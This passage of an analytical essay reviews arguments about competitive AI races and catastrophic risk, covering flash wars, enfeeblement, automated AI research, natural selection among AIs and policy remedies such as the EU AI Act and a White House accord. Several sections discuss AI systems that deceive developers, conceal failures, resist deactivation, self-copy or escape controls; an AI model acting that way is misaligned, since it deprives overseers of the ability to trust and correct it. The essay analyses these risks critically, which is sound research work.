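The paper's example of automatic retaliation is MonsterMind, a system that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was developing to detect and block cyberattacks. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's secrets, described it to Wired in 2014. In the first version of the paper, MonsterMind would strike back with no human involvement. In the last version, it only detects and blocks attacks, though "it was suggested" that it could retaliate in the future. The softer wording is better, because one man's account of a secret programme cannot establish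 what the NSA built. Snowden objected that attackers often route attacks through computers in other countries, so an automatic reply could hit an innocent party.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the danger of false alarms with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty when an early-warning system reported five American missiles on 26 September 1983. Petrov correctly judged the warning to be false. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly begin with so few missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a nuclear counterstrike would have been likely if Petrov had passed on the warning, and that an AI in his place could have started a war.

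Both claims are plausible but uncertain. Petrov's superiors would still have had to make their own decision, and they could have waited for confirmation from ground radar. An AI that launched missiles whenever the satellites reported an attack would have been disastrous, but one that looked for confirmation might have reached Petrov's conclusion. In a race, a government that fears being too slow has a reason to leave out that check.

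The paper's economic example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of stock value vanished in minutes. American regulators later traced the start of the collapse to an automated order to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts in an already volatile market. The futures price stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Stock prices soon recovered most of their losses, and exchanges cancelled many trades made at absurd prices.

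A flash war is the military equivalent of a stock market flash crash: automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. In the paper's scenario, a malfunctioning system mistakenly detects an attack and immediately "retaliates". The other side's systems respond, and the war is over before anyone works out how it began. No institution can pause both sides the way an exchange can halt trading, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards as they could a trade.

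A flash war requires automatic retaliation on both sides. If one government keeps a person in charge of its response, the escalation pauses long enough to investigate. Human decisions are too slow for some weapons, since a ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down a missile. A country with nuclear submarines that would survive a first strike can wait much longer, so the pressure to automate is weakest for some of the most destructive weapons.

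### Replacing employees

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company that refuses to use AI with a clothing maker that keeps its manual looms while its rivals industrialise. AI systems can work day and night, and a company can copy a good one as often as it likes. They warn that mass unemployment could follow and make people dependent on the owners of AI. They answer the usual objection, that people found new jobs when earlier machines destroyed old ones, by arguing that human-level AI could, by definition, do the new jobs as well.

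This answer works only once AI can do nearly everything more cheaply than people can, and employment figures do not yet show a change on that scale. In an August 2025 study of American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. One would expect this pattern if companies automate junior tasks first, although other changes in hiring could contribute to the decline.

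The paper's deeper worry is enfeeblement, the loss of human skill and control that follows from relying on AI for most work and decisions. This would happen without a coup, as people handed over tasks for convenience, the world became too complex to manage without AI, and fewer people had a reason to learn how anything works.

Some evidence suggests that people lose skill when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the introduction to 22.4 percent after it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the decline.

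People can lose a skill without losing control. Few drivers can repair an engine, but they decide where to go and can ask one mechanic to check another's work. Enfeeblement becomes dangerous when nobody can check the AI's work or manage without it. Competition makes this more likely, because a company that pays people to practise skills it rarely needs has higher costs than one that doesn't.

### Ten thousand AI researchers

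The loop could run fastest in AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that can do world-class research. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, each working 100 times as fast as a person, and achieves many decades of progress in a few months. Together, the copies would do as much work as a million people, and each would do 25 years of a person's work in three months.

Research also involves waiting for experiments. Suppose thinking and writing code take up 90 percent of a project's time and AI does them 100 times faster, while training runs take up the other 10 percent and go no faster. The whole project then goes only about nine times faster (1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100)). If training runs take up half the time, it goes less than twice as fast. The 10,000 researchers would also compete for the same computer chips and might duplicate one another's work. They could get around some of these limits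 by designing smaller or more informative experiments, so it is hard to predict how much the limits would slow the process.

AI systems can already automate part of AI development. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program in which a language model rewrites the code of an AI coding agent, tests the new version and keeps useful versions for further changes. The agents' success rate on a standard set of software-repair tasks rose from 20 to 50 percent. But the researchers chose the tests, and the underlying language model stayed the same, so the program did not automate the slow and expensive work of training a better model. Steps that still depend on people can slow the whole process, although it would be unwise to assume that they will continue to need people.

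### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks and colleagues place this delegation in a broader evolutionary argument, which draws on *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). That earlier paper uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. These conditions can apply to AI systems because they do not require genes. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new models on old ones or imitate their rivals, and customers adopt some systems much more widely than others.

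Hendrycks next argues that natural selection tends to favour selfishness. Lions kill cubs fathered by rivals, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear because the more violent lions would have more offspring. He applies this to two AI systems, one instructed to "never break the law" and the other "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has all the first one's options, plus some profitable illegal ones. If it uses them well, its owner does better and more companies copy it. People restrain one another partly because they can return favours, but an AI that thought hundreds of times faster than humans would gain little from cooperating with them.

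*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* defines a selfish trait as any trait that expands an AI's influence at the expense of humans, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI that takes over a job is selfish in this sense, and so is one that becomes too important to a power grid for anyone to switch it off. By this definition, it is easy to show that selfish AI will spread, because companies want to automate work. But the definition also covers power looms, which do not deceive their owners or resist being switched off, so the argument does not show that AI will do either.

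The paper nevertheless concludes that powerful AIs may come to deceive people and prevent their own deactivation. The broad definition supports the concern about enfeeblement, since people can become dependent on a perfectly obedient machine, but it cannot support the conclusion about deception and self-preservation. That support has to come from the example of the two instructions, in which dishonesty gives the AI a specific advantage. The advantage depends on how often the AI gets caught and what happens when it does.

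The economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model of such questions in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. Cowen points out that, at least in the early days, people will reproduce the AIs that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant. He suggests that they can also use the kind of contract that motivates employees whom managers cannot constantly watch, and stop investing in AIs that shirk. Such contracts require an AI that cares about its rewards and cannot simply take them, but his point about people choosing the AIs they like applies to every AI product on sale.

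An invented example shows what a model would need to measure. Suppose rule-breaking AIs win 5 percent more business in each generation than rule-following ones, and developers detect and withdraw a share d of the rule-breakers each generation. The ratio of rule-breakers to rule-followers is then multiplied by 1.05 × (1 − d) per generation. Rule-breaking spreads if d is below about 4.8 percent and dies out if d is higher. With no detection, rule-breakers that start as 1 percent of the population need about 94 generations to reach half. That would take most of a century at one generation a year, but Hendrycks expects AIs could eventually produce several generations in minutes. If customers dislike rule-breaking, as Cowen expects, the 5 percent advantage may not exist.

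### Breeding or natural selection?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by preventing aggressive animals from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided which AI systems to build and release, so GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. They add that a domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could deliberately breed a lethal system.

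An intelligent AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because an AI must already be selfish to have selfish motives to hide. Their reply works against the claim that an AI would scheme to survive, but it is less effective against simpler kinds of deception. Hendrycks notes that an AI can spread by appearing useful without being so, and a system whose developers reward convincing results may learn to conceal failures even if it has no wish to preserve itself.

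*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* responds to the objection that developers could select for unselfish AI by arguing that humans have only "nominal influence" over selection. It gives the example of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a capped-profit structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-focused employees left to found Anthropic, which also came to believe that it had to sell products. The paper argues that even if developers could select for unselfish AI, some would choose selfish AI whenever it was more competitive.

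This history shows that competition changes what developers want, but it doesn't show that they have lost the ability to choose. A breeder who switches from guard dogs to lapdogs because lapdogs sell better still chooses which dogs to breed. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in OpenAI's security tests suggests that developers can select against a dangerous trait when they measure it. "Nominal influence" better describes their control over traits that they cannot see, or that customers reward despite the danger.

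Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels took up this weakness in "Evolvable AI", published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) on 20 April 2026. Their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. In experiments with such ecosystems, cheating and parasitism have emerged among even very simple self-copying programs.

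The three scientists think that breeding AI could fail where breeding animals succeeded. Farmers did not select for traits that help animals escape human control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. AI developers select for intelligence, which may help AI escape. Imperfect controls also favour whatever can get past them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In the invented example above, suppose developers catch one kind of rule-breaker 10 percent of the time and a subtler kind 2 percent of the time. Relative to the rule-followers, the first kind shrinks by 5.5 percent per generation and the second grows by 2.9 percent.

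In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds that chess computers became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program acts only on a chessboard, so it is a poor guide to systems that can write software and use the internet. Boudry replies more convincingly to the worry that many people can now copy and modify AI. Thousands of independent breeders also shaped dogs and crops, and the varied tastes of the people modifying AI make it less likely that every lineage will develop the same selfish traits. If some users breed AI for fraud or addictiveness, the harm comes from human intentions.

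Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but say it would allow AI to move from breeding by humans to an ecosystem. For that to happen, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and keep finding computers to run on while people tried to remove them.

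The two sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous. Boudry thinks some systems will probably escape, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping to hunt the escaped ones. The comparison is reassuring only if the defenders keep up. Most computer viruses cannot devise new attacks by themselves, and an escaped AI that could do so would be much harder to stop.

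## The remedies the paper proposes

Hendrycks and colleagues end their discussion of the AI race with six proposals and a "Positive Vision" of a world without one. In that world, developers release an AI system only when its catastrophic risks are negligible, and they spend years testing each generation before starting the next. Careful analysis sets the pace of research. Every developer trusts the others to act responsibly, so none feels the need to cut corners. Elsewhere, they give a very strict example of a negligible existential risk, under 0.001 percent per century.

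Some of the proposals would change what competitors gain from racing, while others would mainly limit the damage. By December 2026, governments had acted on several of them, but few of the measures were binding on AI companies.

| Proposal | Main effect on the race | Closest measure in December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Makes shortcuts less profitable | EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Yes, for models sold in the EU |
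| Data documentation | Very little | EU summaries of training data | Yes, for models sold in the EU |
| Human oversight of major decisions | Limits the damage from errors | US and Chinese statement on nuclear launch | No |
| AI for cyberdefence | Limits damage and makes attacks less rewarding | US executive order of June 2026 | On federal agencies |
| International coordination | Makes restraint verifiable | Declarations on military AI | No |
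| Public control through a joint project | Reduces the number of rivals | None between the leading AI powers | No |

### Safety regulation and data documentation

If the law requires every company to take the same precautions, a careful company no longer falls behind by taking them. Hendrycks and colleagues want regulators to write such rules before a catastrophe, and to employ independent experts rather than rely on large companies for advice.

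The penalty has to outweigh the gain from breaking the rules. In the two-player example with E = 3, racing reduces a side's expected loss by 0.191 if the rival refrains and by 0.216 if the rival races. A penalty of more than 0.216 that is sure to be imposed would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty must be twice as large.

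The EU's AI Act comes closest to this proposal. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, evaluating a model itself, or ordering a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

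A fine of 3 percent is about eleven days' revenue. Anthropic earned $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and for a company earning that much every quarter, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion. A company might accept that cost to win the race, but losing the European market would hurt it much more. The Act also exempts military uses and most research before release, and it sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

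Critics of regulation often say it favours large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over more sales. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rules should favour only companies with higher safety standards, not those with "more resources and better attorneys". The EU's computing threshold helps because most small developers fall below it. But a start-up that wants to train a frontier model still faces costs that would be trivial for a company with $46 billion a year.

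Data documentation has the weakest connection to racing. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to report and justify the sources of their training data, and argue that using hateful content or personal data contributes to the "frenzied pace" of development. The AI Act already requires a public summary of training content. Documentation can help people whose work or personal information ends up in a model, but a company can document its data fully and still skip safety tests to beat a rival.

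### The White House Accord

The United States has relied more on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check that those controls work, an external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

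The Accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. They must form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by then, and the auditors' work has no deadline.

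Some of the controls address real failures. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that companies will monitor whether their models "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could catch a fault that a hurried company had missed. But the Accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the results. In an assurance game, each side needs evidence that the other is holding back, and a company gets no such evidence from a confidential report to its rival's board.

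### A model of the Accord

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the Accord in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. It covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching that second stage early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

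A company in the race accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule sets the same pace for everyone, the threshold is only r, or 0.25 percent, because no company loses its place in the race by delaying and the rule is based on the whole hazard.

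The model gives these results:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| One company slows to 0.06% and its rivals respond | 35% at each rival | 57% |
| All three raise safety research from 5% to 25% but still race | 75% | 53.6% |
| A common rule delays AI by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule sets the best pace for the industry | 0.06% | 6% |

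The race takes 18 months, or 69 months under the unrestricted common rule. Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Even if audits lead to much more safety research, companies use part of the added safety to go faster.

The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. Companies choose only their research share, which the Accord does not restrict. The model includes no auditor who persuades a board to delay a release and no customers who leave after a bad report. The comparison between one company's restraint and a rule for all is more useful. When one company slows to 0.06 percent, the industry's risk falls by only 27 percent as much as it would if all three did.

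The percentages follow from assumed values and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that the companies spend half their computing power on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. The benefit also depends on safety researchers continuing to learn while capability research slows. If they learned nothing, the common rule would not slow development, because a delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems.

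A common rule at 0.06 percent would nearly stop capability research, which is far more than the EU or the Accord requires. The remaining 6 percent risk is still thousands of times higher than the paper's example of a negligible risk. The 12-month version is easier to imagine as a policy but removes less than half the risk.

In the model, companies would also choose the slower pace they would follow under the common rule if they all immediately published all their capability research, because nobody could get ahead. This conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to limit access to powerful systems because criminals and terrorists could use them. Gan also acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who would read the published findings.

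### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both publicly supported slower AI development. The Associated Press reported that Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

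The lawsuit shows why companies struggle to solve this collective action problem themselves, though it may fail, and public support for a slowdown does not prove an agreement. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down collapses because each company gains by breaking it. A contract with inspections and penalties would be more stable, but it would look much more like a cartel.

In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from a professional society, which claimed that competitive bidding would lead engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The society could not defend its ban on bidding by arguing that competition itself was harmful. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could face the same objection, even if the danger is real.

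Companies have more freedom to develop common safety standards. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits of qualifying standards against the harm to competition. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, helps lead the White House's AI task force, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. That may reassure companies about government enforcement, but private plaintiffs can still sue for triple damages. A law requiring every company to slow down avoids the antitrust problem because companies don't need an agreement with one another to comply.

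### Human oversight and cyberdefence

Hendrycks and colleagues want people rather than AI systems to make important and irreversible decisions, because AI systems can give reasonable answers without being highly reliable. Their main example is nuclear weapons, where a human decision would interrupt a flash war even if both countries kept competing in AI.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no inspections or penalties, and Biden has since left office. The United States had made a broader promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Congress later wrote a policy of requiring human action into the defence authorisation act for 2025, but that law does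 not bind China.

The word "informing" matters, since a president who orders a launch because an AI reported a nonexistent attack has still made a human decision. The joint statement with China covers only the decision, so it would allow either country to automate its warning systems. The American framework for the *National Security Memorandum on AI* calls for "a responsible human chain of command and control" in military uses of AI generally. Such a chain is much less useful if officers have only minutes to decide and no independent way to check the AI's reports.

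Better cyberdefence would reduce the damage from attacks and the incentive to develop them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI to detect intruders, malicious programs and unusual software behaviour. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a US executive order from June 2026, supports greater use of AI against illegal computer access.

Cyberdefence could also make a leading developer more careful by protecting its lead from spies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, theft that cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the safety level from 0.8 to 0.2. But attackers can also use AI that finds weaknesses for defenders, so the benefit depends on who uses it first and how quickly organisations repair their systems.

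### Can anyone verify an international agreement?

Countries could coordinate through informal agreements, common standards or treaties. Hendrycks and colleagues think the best agreements have strong verification and enforcement. Without these, each country in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to cheat.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" proposes monitoring hardware to address the problem of surveillance. Training the most advanced AI takes large numbers of expensive chips, which only a few organisations can afford. The paper argues that governments could track these chips "much like uranium" without spying on everyone who uses a computer. Inspectors could compare sales records with the chips in data centres, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

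The comparison with uranium is useful but too optimistic. Chips emit no radiation, and a smuggler can carry them in ordinary luggage. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips to China in the previous year. Finding a chip also does not reveal whether its owner is using it to serve customers or to train a dangerous model. As developers learn to train models with less computing power, inspectors have to look for smaller hidden data centres.

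Verification does not have to be perfect, because a few missing chips matter little if a dangerous project needs a hundred thousand of them. A major power that refuses to join an agreement is a harder problem. Chip suppliers can pressure a small country by refusing to sell to it, but China makes its own AI chips. An agreement without China or the United States would leave the main competition in place.

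Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a "symmetric international off-switch" that the United States, Britain, China and other countries could use to shut down AI systems quickly in an emergency. If everyone's systems stop together, nobody gains an advantage. The countries would still have to agree on what counts as an emergency and who may use the switch.

### One project instead of many

The most ambitious proposal is direct public control of general-purpose AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues think "may eventually be necessary". Countries could develop advanced AI together, as they study particle physics at CERN, the European research laboratory. Joint development would reduce the number of rivals instead of trying to restrain each one.

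Gan's model suggests why this could help. Going from three competing companies to two reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. A single project has no rival to beat and takes account of the whole hazard, so it would choose the same pace as under the common rule. These results assume that nobody starts a competing project elsewhere.

Cooperating on CERN is easier than cooperating on AI would be, because CERN's members publish their research and discovering a new particle does not give any of them military power. A government that joined an international AI project might keep a secret one at home as insurance. A project limited to one country could intensify the international race. *Against racing to AGI* notes that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). That would end some competition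 between American companies but give China a stronger reason to hurry.

A single project would also concentrate power, which the paper lists as a catastrophic danger. In their chapter on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that restricting AI to a trusted minority could become an "overcorrection" and lead to a lasting totalitarian regime. They propose a democratically accountable body with strong checks and balances, but they do not explain how countries with very different political systems would set one up.

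*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) is more specific about some of the precautions. It recommends plans for dealing with an "internal power grab", limits on AI systems' authority over research, and a separate programme to develop ways of verifying international agreements. These measures are sensible, but leaders who control the project may also control the people responsible for stopping them. Bringing in outside inspectors and giving several governments access to the same system would make a takeover harder, but would also create more opportunities for theft.

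### Deterrence or cooperation

Hendrycks later put more weight on threats. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes combining deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. If one country tries to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. The three call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They also want to keep advanced chips and stolen models away from terrorists, and to strengthen America's chip industry and its military use of AI.

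"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023) appeals to a common interest in survival, whereas deterrence can work between countries that do not trust each other. But sabotage does not deter a country from racing if it only puts that country back where it started. In the worked case with E = 3, racing alone gives an expected loss of 0.309, compared with 0.5 under mutual restraint. If sabotage restores the even contest, the racing country's loss returns to 0.5, so it had nothing to lose by trying. If successful sabotage also adds 0.2 to that loss, through destroyed equipment or reprisals, the threat deters the country only when the chance of success is above 49 percent.

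Rivals may find it hard to judge when to act, because satellites can spot a new data centre but not a breakthrough inside an existing one. A mistaken attack could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. A country that expects sabotage may also hide or fortify its data centres. If the United States strengthens its chip industry and armed forces to stay competitive, China could see this as the start of a race.

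In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give priority to cooperation. They identify four beliefs behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who gets it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. They argue that racing is dangerous even if all four are true, and they also question whether AGI would bring such dominance and whether rivals are determined to race.

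Supporters of racing have a serious argument that a slowdown could delay safety solutions as well as dangers, because more advanced models give researchers better systems to study and may help with the research itself. The same uncertainty affects Gan's estimate of the benefits of delay. It favours an agreement that slows capability research but allows safety research to continue, although the two are often hard to separate.

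The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" may help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes a Manhattan Project for AI because rivals would probably respond with sabotage or a race of their own. Whether to start with cooperation or threats depends on whether China is already committed to racing, as does the case for American restraint. If China is committed, deterrence becomes more useful, provided the United States can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary data centre. Treaty inspectors would need to make the same distinction, so better verification would be valuable under either strategy.
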